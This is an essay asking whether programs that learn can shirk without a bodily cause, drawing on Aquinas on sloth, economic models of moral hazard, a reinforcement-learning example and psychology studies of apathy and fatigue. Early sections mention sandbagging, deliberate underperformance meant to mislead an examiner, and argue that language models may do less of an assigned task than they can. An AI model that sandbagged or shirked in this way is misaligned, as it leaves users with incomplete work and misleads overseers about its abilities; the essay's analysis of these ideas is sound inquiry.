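# Can learned agents develop shirking without any biological cause?

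## What shirking is and why it was tied to the body

Shirking is doing less of an assigned task than one is able to do, for a reason other than misunderstanding it. A night guard who skips half the rounds is shirking, and so is a student who hands in two pages of an assigned five but could have written the rest. People have long blamed shirking on the body, because muscles tire, appetites distract, and some brain injuries leave patients able to act but slow to start. On this view, an agent without a body should have no reason to shirk.

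Programs that learn make it possible to check whether shirking needs a biological cause. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a program. A learned agent is a program that acquired its way of choosing through training instead of having a programmer write it. Some learned agents stand still, end a task early or leave the work to a teammate. Whether that is shirking, and whether its cause is indirectly biological, depends on how we define "shirking" and "biological cause", which people use loosely in ordinary speech.

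### Four conditions

An agent shirks a task when all of these hold:

1. It can do the task.
2. Someone assigned it the task.
3. It does less than the task requires.
4. It would do more if its incentives, its instructions or its training changed.

Inability is the easiest thing to confuse with shirking because the output looks the same. Raising the stakes distinguishes them, since a clerk who cannot read Greek cannot translate a letter even for double pay. Retraining can give a program a skill it lacked, so the evidence that it was able to do the task has to come from before the retraining. An agent that misread the task will also do more under clearer instructions, so improvement after a change of wording is evidence of shirking only if the new wording adds urging and no new information.

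Sensible economy is not shirking, because it does not involve doing less than the task requires. A researcher who stops searching once the answer is certain could have done more but has still finished the job. Refusal is harder to separate from shirking, because someone who refuses may technically meet all four conditions. But an agent that refuses rejects the assignment openly, usually because of what the task is for, and the person who gave it knows to find another way to get it done. Deliberate underperformance in tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is meant to mislead an examiner about what the agent can do, and saving work is at most a side effect.

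The conditions leave out motive. The psychiatrist and philosopher Neel Burton includes it in *How to Go From Lazy to Idle* (2014). He writes that people are lazy when they can do something they ought to do but are reluctant because of the effort, and so do it badly, do something less strenuous, or do nothing. This is a good account of laziness in people, but applying it to programs would settle whether shirking requires a body before anyone had looked at the evidence, since nobody can tell by watching a program whether it minds effort.

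Current AI systems can perform below their ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared six language models, which are programs trained to predict human text and then trained further to carry out tasks. It tested them at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem. The higher setting raised five of the six scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7. The five could evidently do better than they did by default. This alone is not shirking, because a person chose the default and the models worked at the level they were set to.

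The same comparison also suggests that "less" work is ambiguous. On tasks where a shared workspace contained a problem that belonged to nobody, one model at high effort wrote 26% more text per run but made 54 tool calls (requests to open a file or run a program) instead of 89. It put its effort into its own task and read less of the workspace. It therefore did more work by word count but less by the number of things it looked at, and which count matters depends only on the assignment.

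### Aquinas on why demons cannot be slothful

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave a clear early statement that reluctance to work needs a body. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he asked which sins a fallen angel, or demon, could commit. He held that angels are minds without bodies, and that a nature can want only what somehow suits it. A bodiless mind can commit pride, by refusing to submit to its superior, and envy, by resenting another's good as an obstacle to its own standing. Aquinas then considered the objection that sloth, avarice and anger are also sins of the spirit, so demons should be capable of them too.

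Aquinas answered that avarice, properly speaking, is greed for possessions that serve human life, and that anger is a passion, which demons can have only metaphorically. Sloth, in the English of CCEL's *Whether only the sin of pride and envy can exist*, is a sadness that makes a man sluggish in spiritual exercises "because they weary the body", which does not apply to demons. The Latin in BKV's *Articulus 2* differs slightly: *propter corporalem laborem; qui Daemonibus non competit*, "on account of bodily labour, which does not belong to demons". The masculine pronoun *qui* refers to *laborem*, so demons lack bodily labour itself, and the translators added the weariness.

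Sloth, the argument goes, is reluctance on account of bodily toil, so a spirit such as a demon, which does no bodily toil, has no sloth. The same argument applies equally well to a program. But it depends on that definition of sloth, and Aquinas did not keep to it.

*Of Sloth*, a question of the *Summa*, defines sloth (*acedia* in Latin) as sorrow at a spiritual good, specifically the divine good, in which charity, the love of God, ought to rejoice. Aquinas rejected defining it by toil, because if sloth meant shunning spiritual goods as toilsome or troublesome to the body, nothing would separate it from the ordinary vices of comfort. He gave the body a smaller role. Monks who fast suffer most from sloth towards midday, he explained, when they begin to feel hunger and the heat of the sun, because bodily discomfort disposes people to sorrow. A disposing condition makes a fault more likely without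 defining it, and the fault can also arise in other ways.

In *Sloth*, the philosopher Rebecca Konyndyk DeYoung builds on this longer account. She describes sloth as resistance to what the love of God demands of a person, above all the slow surrender of old attachments. It can show as bodily idleness or restless busyness, so a monk who fills the day with errands to avoid prayer is as slothful as one who sleeps through it. When Aquinas writes of "the flesh utterly prevailing over the spirit", DeYoung takes "flesh" to mean the whole unreformed self, including its will, rather than only the body.

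DeYoung gives another reason for the angels' immunity to sloth. Sloth presupposes a change of character that takes time, but grace in an angel reaches completion in a single act of will, so an angel has no long period in which to hang back. This reason fits the longer account of sloth well, but in the passage DeYoung cites for it, Aquinas gives a different reason, which concerns bodily labour. If DeYoung's reason is nonetheless better, spirits are immune because they have no unfinished task, and programs have many unfinished tasks.

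Scholars disagree about what kind of sorrow Aquinas meant in his account of sloth. DeYoung (2011), in *Aquinas on the Vice of Sloth*, sees a real difficulty in how Aquinas could consistently class sloth as a spiritual vice, but thinks the sorrow can be purely an act of will. *Vicious Sorrow*, an article on the same part of the *Summa*, traces sloth to the passion of sorrow and the sensitive appetite, the part of the soul that feels passions, and denies that the vice begins as a spiritual choice. Aquinas held that the sensitive appetite has a bodily organ, so if the sorrow must begin as a passion, a bodiless mind cannot be slothful. If the sorrow can be purely an act of will, the lack of a body does not rule out sloth.

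The link with physical work still came early. Evagrius of Pontus, a fourth-century monk in the Egyptian desert, described a demon that made a monk hate his cell and long to leave it. Evagrius's disciple John Cassian brought the desert practices to western Europe, where each monk had to help support a community, and prescribed manual labour as a remedy. Even then, as DeYoung noted in an earlier version of the essay for The Other Journal, a monk who avoided manual work was slothful only if he did so out of discontent with the monastic calling. According to DeYoung, sloth lost its connection to that calling in later centuries and came to mean idleness. DeYoung admits that this history is partly speculative, but it would explain why a vice of the will came to look like a bodily weakness.

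This dispute matters less for programs than it might seem to, because an agent can shirk without the sorrow at a good that sloth requires. It only has to do less of its assigned task than it could. Aquinas also described one way a bodiless mind could fall short without any feeling. According to New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, angels have no passions to restrict their reason, yet an angel can still choose a good thing without heeding the rule that governs it. This requires no ignorance, Aquinas wrote, "but merely absence of consideration of the things which ought to be considered". He was writing about the devil's pride, and it would be a stretch to call this laziness, but his system did allow for neglect without fatigue.

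### The same claim about machines

Philosophers have already used the angels to think about computers. In an essay for Public Discourse (2024), Dhananjay Jagannathan describes teaching a seminar on them to escape an "organic prejudice", the assumption that only creatures like humans can have minds. Jagannathan remained sceptical, arguing that a language model has no purposes of its own and therefore no will. If that is right, a program cannot be slothful in any of Aquinas's senses, but it can still meet the four conditions, which concern what an agent does and what would change its behaviour.

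Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, makes a more practical version of the claim in *The peril of laziness lost* (2026). Cantrill starts from a joke by Larry Wall, the creator of the Perl programming language, who listed laziness among a programmer's virtues. A programmer with limited time works to find a simple design now to save trouble later. Cantrill argues that language models have no such limit, because "work costs nothing to an LLM", and so they pile up code that no tired human would have written. Cantrill's example is a developer who boasted of 37,000 lines a day. Another engineer examined the developer's site and found that it loaded several test harnesses and eight versions of one logo, one of them an empty file.

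Cantrill may well be right that models write bloated code, but bloat is poor evidence that they cannot shirk. Cantrill himself says the hard part of the job is finding the simple design. Much like the monk with his errands, a model that writes thousands of lines and skips that part has done less of the job.

The premise that work costs a program nothing needs more care. Economists have modelled shirking for decades with a cost of effort and no body in sight. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1982. Members of a team produce something together. Each chooses how much effort to put in, bears the cost of it alone, and receives only a share of the result. Write *Y′* for what one more unit of a member's effort adds to the team's output, *c′* for what that unit costs the member, and *α* for the member's share. The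 member holds back, to the team's loss, whenever

*α* · *Y′* < *c′* < *Y′*.

Suppose four people split their earnings equally. One of them could bring in 100 by working an extra hour, but values having that hour off at 40. The extra work would leave the team 60 better off overall, but the worker would receive only 25 of the 100, and so goes home. The others cannot simply pay for the extra hour if they cannot see how long each person worked.

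The inequality applies whether the cost is sore muscles, boredom or a fee. A program therefore doesn't need physical discomfort to shirk, but it does need something that functions as *c′*, and the question is where it could get one.

### Three meanings of "biological cause"

People who say that shirking has a biological cause may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would refute them differs.

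They may mean that only living tissue can produce shirking. This is a claim that an agent's substrate, the physical material it runs on, matters. A single clear case of shirking by a program on computer chips would refute it.

People who say shirking has a biological cause may mean that it comes from bodily need. Effort is a burden to an animal because it has a body to keep fed, rested and unhurt, and an animal that wasted energy would leave fewer young. Some theorists go further and hold that any real motivation requires a vulnerable body. An agent can have something like bodily needs without living tissue, as a simulated animal does if it must eat to stay in the simulation. A person has living tissue but may skimp because the pay scheme rewards speed, in which case the motive comes from the scheme. To refute the claim about need, one has to find an agent that shirks even though avoiding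 the effort protects no body, real or simulated.

They may instead mean that the habit is inherited by copying. A program might hold back effort because it learned from people who do. The program would have no body, and holding back would not protect one, but the habit would still have started with tired, busy people.

Shirking is harder to interpret in language models than in programs trained from scratch, because language models may be copying people. A program that starts with random behaviour and learns only from a score has no human examples to copy. If it begins to shirk, the cause lies in the score, the way it learns, or the task. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including excuses, summaries offered in place of the full work, and promises to finish later. When it stops halfway through a task, a defender of the biological view can reply that it is imitating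 humans.

A looser sense of "biological cause" would make the claim true by default, because humans build the programs and choose the scores, and so are indirectly a cause of everything a program does. The same is true of thermostats, yet nobody thinks a thermostat switches off for biological reasons.

### How a program learns what to do

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward is a number. Suppose a program steers a cart in a storeroom with three boxes to deliver. The state is the situation the program faces, here the number of boxes left. In every state it has two actions, to carry a box or to stop for the day. The designer sets the reward at +1 for each box delivered and, to discourage wasted trips, −0.2 for each trip. An episode is one run of the task, from the first choice until the program stops or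 the boxes run out. The policy is the program's rule for choosing, given as the probability of each action in each state.

At first the policy chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to deliver the next box or stop. Half of the episodes end at once and score 0, while one in eight delivers all three boxes and scores 2.4. The average over all episodes is 0.7. Training compares each episode's score with that average and adjusts the policy, making the choices in a 2.4 episode more likely and an immediate stop less likely. After enough episodes, the cart delivers all three boxes.

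If the designer now raises the penalty for a trip from 0.2 to 1.2, each delivery scores −0.2 and a full day's work scores −0.6. The best possible score is 0, which the cart gets by stopping at once, so the same procedure will teach it to stay where it is. The cart can carry boxes and the designer gave it that job, but it delivers none. It would learn to deliver them all if the penalty were lowered.

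The cart does exactly what its reward favours, which is why the definition measures effort against the assignment rather than the reward. The designer wanted boxes moved but wrote a reward that favours leaving them. Whether to call the result shirking or a badly specified reward is partly a matter of taste, but the trip charge plays the same role as *c′* without representing fatigue or any need of the cart's.

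Language models are trained in more stages. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, only to predict the next fragment of a word. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely. Nobody labels the text as diligent or slack, and a model that predicts human writing well has to predict people's shortcuts too. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and after that they apply reinforcement learning. The state is now the text so far, an action is the next fragment, the policy is the model itself, and an episode is a whole answer or a whole job carried out with tools. The reward may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to imitate their judgements, or from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Stopping is also an action, because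 the model ends its answer by producing a special marker, and training makes that marker more or less likely at each point in the text. An early stop in a finished model can therefore come from the human writing, the reward or both, and we can't tell which from the stop alone.

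## How people weigh effort against reward, and what apathy changes

It is just as hard to tell why a person has left work undone. Someone who never weeds the garden may find the digging too hard or care too little about the garden, and the result is the same. Psychologists try to separate these causes by offering people many small jobs, each with a stated amount of work and reward, and recording which ones they take.

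Much of this research concerns apathy. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Béreau, Van Waes and colleagues, 2023) defines it clinically as a lasting reduction in goal-directed behaviour that disrupts daily life and shows in at least two of three ways: less initiative, less interest and weaker emotional responses. About 40% of people with Parkinson's disease have it. Apathy often accompanies depression but does not involve sadness, guilt or hopelessness. Apathy provides some of the best evidence linking shirking to the body, because people with a brain disease who can still move and think do less than they used to.

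### The accept-or-refuse task

Le Heron, Manohar and colleagues (2018) describe the standard experiment most fully in *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease*. Participants see a cartoon apple tree on a screen, with between 1 and 15 apples, each worth a penny. The height of a bar on the trunk shows how hard they must squeeze a hand grip to win the apples, from 10% to 80% of their own maximum force. Six rewards and six levels of effort make 36 offers, and each comes up five times, so every participant makes 180 decisions. A participant who accepts an offer has five seconds to reach the required force and hold it for at least one second. One who refuses waits the same five seconds, so refusing doesn't save time.

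Several features of the design keep inability and tiredness from affecting the results. The computer scaled the required force to each person's maximum, so weak and strong participants faced the same relative demand. Participants practised every level beforehand, switched hands, rested between blocks and had to squeeze on only three-quarters of the offers they accepted. Both patients and healthy volunteers reached the required force on more than 96% of attempts, so they rarely refused because they couldn't squeeze hard enough. They also accepted offers about as often at the end of the session as at the start.

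Other researchers replace the squeeze with mental work, such as a memory problem, or ask people to choose between an easy, badly paid job and a hard, better paid one.

Participants were asked to decide whether each offer was worth it. Nobody assigned them the squeeze, so refusing it is not shirking as section 1 defined it. The task measures how much work a person will do for a given return when free to choose. That willingness presumably also affects how much of an assigned job a person does, but a worker with a duty or a supervisor has other reasons to carry on.

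### Putting a price on effort

Effort discounting is the fall in a reward's value as the work needed to get it rises. A simple equation for it is

*V* = *R* − *kE*²,

where *V* is the value of the offer, *R* the reward, *E* the effort and *k* the weight a person gives to effort. Saleh, Le Heron and colleagues (2021), in *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease*, squared the effort term because research on movement suggests that the felt cost of a force grows faster than the force itself. If *k* is 0.25, going from effort level 1 to level 2 takes 0.75 off the value of an offer, while going from level 4 to level 5 takes off 2.25.

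The main alternatives are a linear model, *V* = *R* − *kE*, in which every extra unit of effort lowers the value by the same amount, and a hyperbolic model, *V* = *R* / (1 + *kE*), which resembles the equations psychologists use for delayed rewards. Le Heron and colleagues used an exponential model, in which the value falls by a constant proportion with each unit of effort. The table shows the value of a reward of 6 under each model, with *k* chosen so that all four give the same value at effort 4.

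| Model | *k* | Effort 2 | Effort 4 | Effort 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: *R* − *kE*² | 0.25 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Linear: *R* − *kE* | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic: *R* / (1 + *kE*) | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Exponential: *R* · exp(−*kE*) | 0.27 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.2 |

In the squared and linear models, a given effort lowers an offer's value by the same amount whatever the reward, so a hard enough job has a negative value. In the hyperbolic and exponential models, effort removes a share of the reward, so the value never falls below zero, and a person would refuse an offer only if its value also had to exceed some minimum. Le Heron and colleagues added a constant to their equation that can serve as this minimum. They preferred the exponential model after comparing several, but a later study of the same kind of task, described below, found that linear terms predicted choices best.

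People are not perfectly consistent, and may accept an offer on one occasion and refuse it on the next. Researchers therefore turn value into a probability with a logistic rule:

*V* = *b* + *wR* − *kE*²

*P*(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*V*)).

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to reward, and *b* is their bias towards accepting any offer, or towards refusing if *b* is negative. A person has a 50% chance of accepting an offer with a value of 0, an 88% chance if the value is 2, and a 12% chance if it is −2. Researchers fit the model by finding the *w*, *k* and *b* that best reproduce a person's answers. Some use *E* in place of *E*².

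### Two changes that look alike

For a person with *w* = 1, *k* = 0.25 and no bias, an offer of 6 at effort 4 is worth 6 − 0.25 × 16 = 2, so the person will probably accept it. If *k* doubles to 0.5, the value falls to 6 − 8 = −2. If *k* stays at 0.25 but the weight on reward halves, the value falls to 3 − 4 = −1. The person will probably refuse in both cases, because effort is more of a burden in the first and the reward is less appealing in the second.

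A wider range of offers helps less than one might expect in telling the two people apart. The person with the doubled *k* leans towards accepting whenever *R* is greater than 0.5*E*². The person with the halved *w* leans towards accepting whenever 0.5*R* is greater than 0.25*E*², which is the same condition. If both always took the better option, they would refuse exactly the same offers.

Someone who weighs effort twice as heavily and someone who cares half as much about reward differ only in how consistent their choices are. The net value of every offer, positive or negative, is half as large for the second person, so their choices are closer to random. The fitted weights separate the two only by this difference, so someone who came to weigh effort twice as heavily and also became twice as erratic would have the same fitted weights as someone who cared half as much about reward. The exponential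 model separates them better, because in that model a heavier weight on effort affects hard jobs most, while a lighter weight on reward affects easy ones too.

An early experiment may have run into this difficulty. Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues (2015), in *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy*, tested 30 healthy young adults with a program that adjusted each offer according to earlier answers, to find the point at which a person would accept half the time. None of the three fitted weights correlated with how apathetic people said they were, but the position of the line between offers they would accept and offers they would refuse did. People who reported less initiative were willing to make less effort for the smallest rewards, with a correlation of 0.57. The line's position depends on ratios between the weights, so it can shift with apathy even when no single weight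 does.

### What the studies of apathy found

Le Heron and colleagues studied CADASIL, an inherited disease that damages the brain's small blood vessels and the white matter connecting its regions. They compared 19 patients, 11 of them apathetic, with 19 healthy people. The apathetic patients' acceptance rate was 14 percentage points lower than the other patients'. The difference was in low-reward offers; they accepted high-reward offers as often as anyone else, even when the squeeze was hard. The fitted reward weight was lower in the apathetic patients, while the effort weight and the general bias did not differ significantly. But with only 11 apathetic patients and 8 others, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort weight.

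A separate test supports the explanation based on reward. The same participants could earn up to 0, 10 or 50 pence by looking quickly at a target, with no offer to accept or refuse. Larger sums widened the pupils of the apathetic patients less than those of the others. Across all participants, the pupil response correlated at 0.45 with the reward weight from the apple task. Greater aversion to squeezing and more erratic answers alone would not obviously explain why the apathetic patients' pupils reacted less to money.

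Saleh and colleagues tested 82 patients with the more common form of small vessel disease, which starts later in life and is not inherited the way CADASIL is. A regression on their choices gave a different result from the CADASIL study. The more apathetic patients refused more low-reward offers and more high-effort offers, so both reward and effort seemed to be involved.

The team then analysed the same decisions with a drift diffusion model, which uses how long people take to answer as well as what they choose. The model treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, and the drift rate is the average speed and direction of that build-up. Apathy was associated with a lower baseline drift towards accepting and a change in the effect of reward, but with no detectable change in the effect of effort (*p* = 0.22). Whether effort deterred the apathetic patients more therefore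 depended on which model the researchers fitted. Depression was instead associated with a higher threshold, as though depressed patients needed more evidence before deciding either way.

Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, studied depression rather than apathy, but used nearly the same task, with 16 kinds of offer and 80 decisions. They compared 31 people with both Parkinson's disease and depression, 31 with Parkinson's alone, 34 with depression alone and 29 with neither. They predicted that people with both conditions would care less about reward and mind effort more. The fitted reward weight was lower in that group than in each of the others, as predicted, but the effort weight and the bias did not differ significantly between groups.

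People in this study succeeded less often as the squeezes got harder, so some may have refused because they expected to fail, which would be closer to inability than to unwillingness. But the groups failed at similar rates, and the researchers adjusted their regressions for success. They also tested the Parkinson's patients on and off their usual medication, which boosts dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes. The medication raised the reward weight in patients without depression but had no detectable effect on it in those with depression.

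Results in healthy volunteers were less clear. Derosiere, Vassiliadis and colleagues (2025), in *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects*, offered 45 people (average age 25) between 1 and 20 euro cents to tense their biceps. Neither the effort weight nor the reward weight correlated with apathy, though the data only weakly favoured no relation, by a factor of about three for effort and two for reward. Yet the most apathetic quarter of the group accepted only 68% of the high-reward offers, against 92% in the least apathetic quarter. Derosiere and colleagues suggest that the fitted weights, which summarise a person's answers to all the offers, may miss a difference confined to a few of them. That is plausible, but the correlation between apathy and refusing the hardest, best-paid offer only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046), so it may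 not hold up in a larger group.

Kim, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, studied choices between everyday activities instead of hand-grip tasks for small payments. They asked 158 healthy people aged 60 to 90 to rate activities such as watching television or going to the park on 19 qualities, and then to choose between pairs of activities. Most of the ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers called effort, reward and "should". More apathetic people gave more weight to effort, and each one-standard-deviation rise in apathy was associated with an increase of about 15%. Their weighting of reward did not differ detectably. Planning, mental effort and the difficulty of getting started accounted for most of the difference, and physical effort for little of it. A drift diffusion model of the same choices gave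 an estimate in the same direction, but its margin of error included zero.

The "should" cluster is relevant because shirking concerns assigned work, and the grip experiments leave duty out. People were more likely to choose an activity they felt they ought to do, but obligation affected their choices far less than effort or reward did. On the same scale, the coefficients were about 2 for obligation, 11 for effort and 16 for reward. Apathy did not detectably change the weight of obligation. However, the choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to answer to anyone for them.

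### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is about words, because researchers use "reduced reward sensitivity" for different patterns. In both forms of small vessel disease, apathetic patients refused more low-reward offers than other patients did but accepted high-reward ones about as often. Among people with Parkinson's, larger rewards did less to increase acceptance in those who were depressed. The fitted effects of reward can even differ in direction. Le Heron and colleagues found a lower reward weight in apathetic patients, whereas in the drift model of Saleh and colleagues the size of the reward made *more* difference to apathetic patients, because small rewards put them off and large ones did not. Bonnelle and colleagues had seen something similar in 50 healthy volunteers, in the experiment that led up to their choice task. The more apathetic volunteers squeezed less hard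 on average but increased their force by a larger percentage when the stake rose from 10 pence to a pound.

The kinds of reward and effort differ too. Someone may be indifferent to a few pence and still look forward to seeing a friend. Kim and colleagues cite a study of frontotemporal dementia in which apathetic patients responded less to money but not to other rewards. Squeezing a grip takes force but no planning, whereas the apathetic people in Kim and colleagues' own study were burdened by planning and getting started.

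The studies also tested different kinds of people. Kim and colleagues recruited healthy volunteers, mostly with mild symptoms, who may have little in common with patients who have lost much of their white matter. The patient studies mix apathy with depression, medication and different kinds of brain damage.

A more basic problem is that the task removes what apathetic people may find hardest, which is starting things unprompted. Clinicians describe apathy largely as a failure to do this. In the laboratory, a tree appears, the computer prompts the person to answer, and a signal shows when to squeeze. Le Heron and colleagues noted that their apathetic patients moved normally once prompted, and suggested that such cues may bypass the impairment. A patient might accept most of the offers in the experiment and then spend the afternoon at home doing nothing, because nobody there makes an offer.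 The equation has no term for starting unprompted, because it only describes how people respond to an offer they have already been given.

The most dependable result across these studies is that apathetic patients turn down more offers. In small vessel disease, the evidence for reduced sensitivity to reward is better than the evidence for increased aversion to effort, mainly because of the pupil test. I would not extend that conclusion to apathy in general.

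### What illness does and does not explain

The body can change how much work an animal or a person will do. Béreau and colleagues describe experiments in which rats choose between pressing a lever for a food they like and eating ordinary food without working for it. Drugs that block dopamine make the rats choose the ordinary food more often. The drugged rats still move normally, and they still prefer the food they like when both take the same work. Since the experimenters gave the drug, the change in chemistry must have caused the change in behaviour.

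The evidence from patients' brains is less direct. Le Heron and colleagues found that apathetic patients had more damage in white matter connecting regions that other research links to weighing effort and reward. More damage in two of these white matter areas was associated with a lower reward weight. In the larger study by Saleh and colleagues, damage in such tracts was associated with a lower baseline drift towards accepting, but not with the effect of reward or effort. The damage seems to matter, but it isn't yet clear which terms of the equation it affects.

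The weights vary among healthy people, and the equation contains no term for nerves, muscles or dopamine, so none of this shows that reduced effort requires illness or a body. Anything that raises *k* or lowers *w* will produce more refusals. For the storeroom cart in section 1, the penalty for each trip served as *k*, and the designer raised it by changing a number.

A defender of the biological view could fairly reply that a fitted equation describes choices without showing what produces them. Saying that a man refuses hard jobs because his effort weight is high is nearly circular, since the weight is estimated from his choices. The same *k* could summarise the effect of a sore wrist or of a belief, learned from past failures, that trying is useless. A patient and a cart could therefore fit the same equation and have nothing else in common, just as a savings account and a colony of bacteria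 can follow the same growth curve.

The reply is correct, but it weakens the biological view as well. If researchers cannot infer the cause of a refusal from the equation, they cannot use the weights fitted to patients to show that reluctance to work requires a body. The case for a bodily cause has to rest on the drug, scan and pupil results, which are evidence about the animals and people tested. Researchers can look for the cause more directly in a program, by changing its reward or training and seeing whether it then does the work. It is still unclear why people value a reward less when it takes effort, and fatigue is only one proposed explanation.

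## Why effort has a cost: fatigue, time and lost opportunity

Fatigue is most convincing as an explanation when the work is physical. Muscles burn more fuel when they contract harder or for longer, and an animal has to find food to replace it. People's judgements of effort followed the same pattern in *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, where 18 volunteers squeezed a grip for a payoff and rated how costly each squeeze had been. They could do the task throughout, keeping up the required force for almost 99% of the required time, but their cost ratings still rose with the duration and difficulty of the squeeze. The size of the payoff made no significant difference to the ratings.

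Mental work is harder to explain this way, because thinking hard does not obviously use anything up. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, and in 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others identified that supply as glucose, or blood sugar. The evidence came mostly from experiments in which people did two tasks in a row. Those who had to control themselves in the first task seemed to give up sooner or do worse in the second.

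Later attempts to reproduce this mostly failed. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had run the same two-task experiment on more than 2,000 people. On average, the demanding first task changed performance on the second by 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. If self-control is not lost, there is no loss to attribute to glucose. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) add in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with what a person is thinking about. A general shortage of fuel should also impair vision as much as self-control, but it does not.

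These experiments lasted minutes, however, and people complain of mental fatigue after hours.

### A day of hard mental work

Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people work at a computer for six and a quarter hours, with a letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's colour told participants whether to sort it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. In the other, they had to say whether it matched an earlier letter. For 24 participants, the colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and they compared each letter with the one three back. For the other 16, the colour changed once in every 24 letters, and they compared each letter with the previous one. Both groups worked the same hours, so any difference between them came from the difficulty of the work, not from boredom or the time of day.

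Between blocks of the letter task, participants chose between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback was a wait for the money, half an hour of the letter task after the experiment, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the smaller sums so that each person started the day choosing them about half the time. As the day went on, the hard-task group chose the smaller sums more often, while the easy-task group did not. The shift appeared for waiting, mental effort and physical effort, but not for risk (*p* = 0.98).

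In the choice equation in section 2, the day's work changed the bias *b* rather than the weight *k*. Tired participants became more likely to choose the lower-cost option, but not measurably more sensitive to each extra unit of cost.

They also kept up their assigned work, perhaps because correct answers earned money. Both groups stayed above 80% correct, and accuracy fell no faster in the hard-task group. Reported tiredness rose by the same amount in both groups. The clearest effect of a hard day was therefore on which further work people would take on, which differs from shirking a job they already had.

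To explain the shift, Wiehler and colleagues looked at glutamate, the main chemical that brain cells use to excite one another. Too much of it outside the cells is toxic. The researchers proposed that sustained mental control makes glutamate build up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people override habits. The brain would then limit the build-up by making that region harder to use, so reluctance after a long day would be a safety mechanism.

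They measured glutamate in the scanner during the first, third and fifth of the day's five sessions. By the end, the hard-task group had more of it in the prefrontal region than the easy-task group, but the groups did not differ in the visual cortex. The prefrontal difference arose because glutamate fell in the easy-task group; it did not rise in the hard-task group. A second scan measured how freely glutamate and the related substance glutamine moved. Movement increased in the hard-task group, as it would if more of the glutamate were outside the cells. People with a larger increase also shifted further towards options that required less effort or a shorter wait (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation between this shift and the amount of glutamate was 0.30 and not significant.

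Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, checked whether the difference in glutamate was plausible. The groups differed by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space outside the cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. The normal level is about 0.003, and a few hundredths of a millimole per litre kills cells within a few minutes, so the participants would have had brain damage. Möller also calculates that even if every synapse released its glutamate at once, the total would rise by only about 0.15%, far too little for the scanner to detect.

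This seems to me to rule out a toxic build-up as the explanation for the measured gap, though a much smaller build-up could still occur undetected. Möller suggests other causes, such as faster metabolism in working cells or changes in blood sugar under stress. The easy task may also have become routine, so the region had less to do. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody scanned the participants before they began work. Möller still finds it plausible that hard thinking uses up some resource other than blood glucose.

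Later work has pursued the metabolic idea without settling on a mechanism. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* used a stronger scanner to examine a different region, nearer the middle of the frontal lobe. People with more lactate and aspartate there were more averse to mental effort. Those who chose the most demanding work tended to have middling glutamate levels, an inverted-U relationship. These differences between people need not have the same cause as the change in one person over a day. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* is a review that proposes a hypothesis about the balance of ions around brain cells. It describes evidence that brain activity takes several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one.

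Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence of cause. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, temporarily disrupted part of the lateral prefrontal cortex before people decided whether to do a memory task. After the disruption, rewards lost value more steeply as the required effort increased, yet their model of the choices indicated less fatigue after accumulated work. The state of this tissue clearly affects willingness to work, but if one intervention can increase reluctance while reducing fatigue, fatigue cannot be the only source of that reluctance.

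### Effort as a lost opportunity

A person can find a task tedious in its first minute, before any mental resource has run out. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) explain this by what the person could be doing instead. The mental processes needed for planning, or for holding things in memory, can serve only a few tasks at a time. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of their next-best use. Kurzban and colleagues argue that people experience the calculation of this cost as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to withdraw those processes from the present task.

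A student doing sums should therefore find them more of a strain when friends are playing outside the window than when the house is empty, although the sums take the same amount of thought. Higher pay should also restore performance, because it makes the task more worthwhile relative to the alternatives. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that it often does, even in exhausted people, which is hard to explain if a supply has run out.

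They also make two objections to explaining fatigue this way. If a better activity is available, the brain could switch to it without first producing an unpleasant feeling. And people with burnout or depression are often too tired to enjoy the alternatives that tiredness is supposed to make them pursue. The second objection is stronger, though a mechanism can serve a purpose and still go wrong in illness, as pain does. The results of the day-long experiment are also hard to explain this way. Being occupied with hard letter tasks gives people a reason to want to leave them, but it does not obviously explain why they would accept less money to avoid waiting for a bank transfer.

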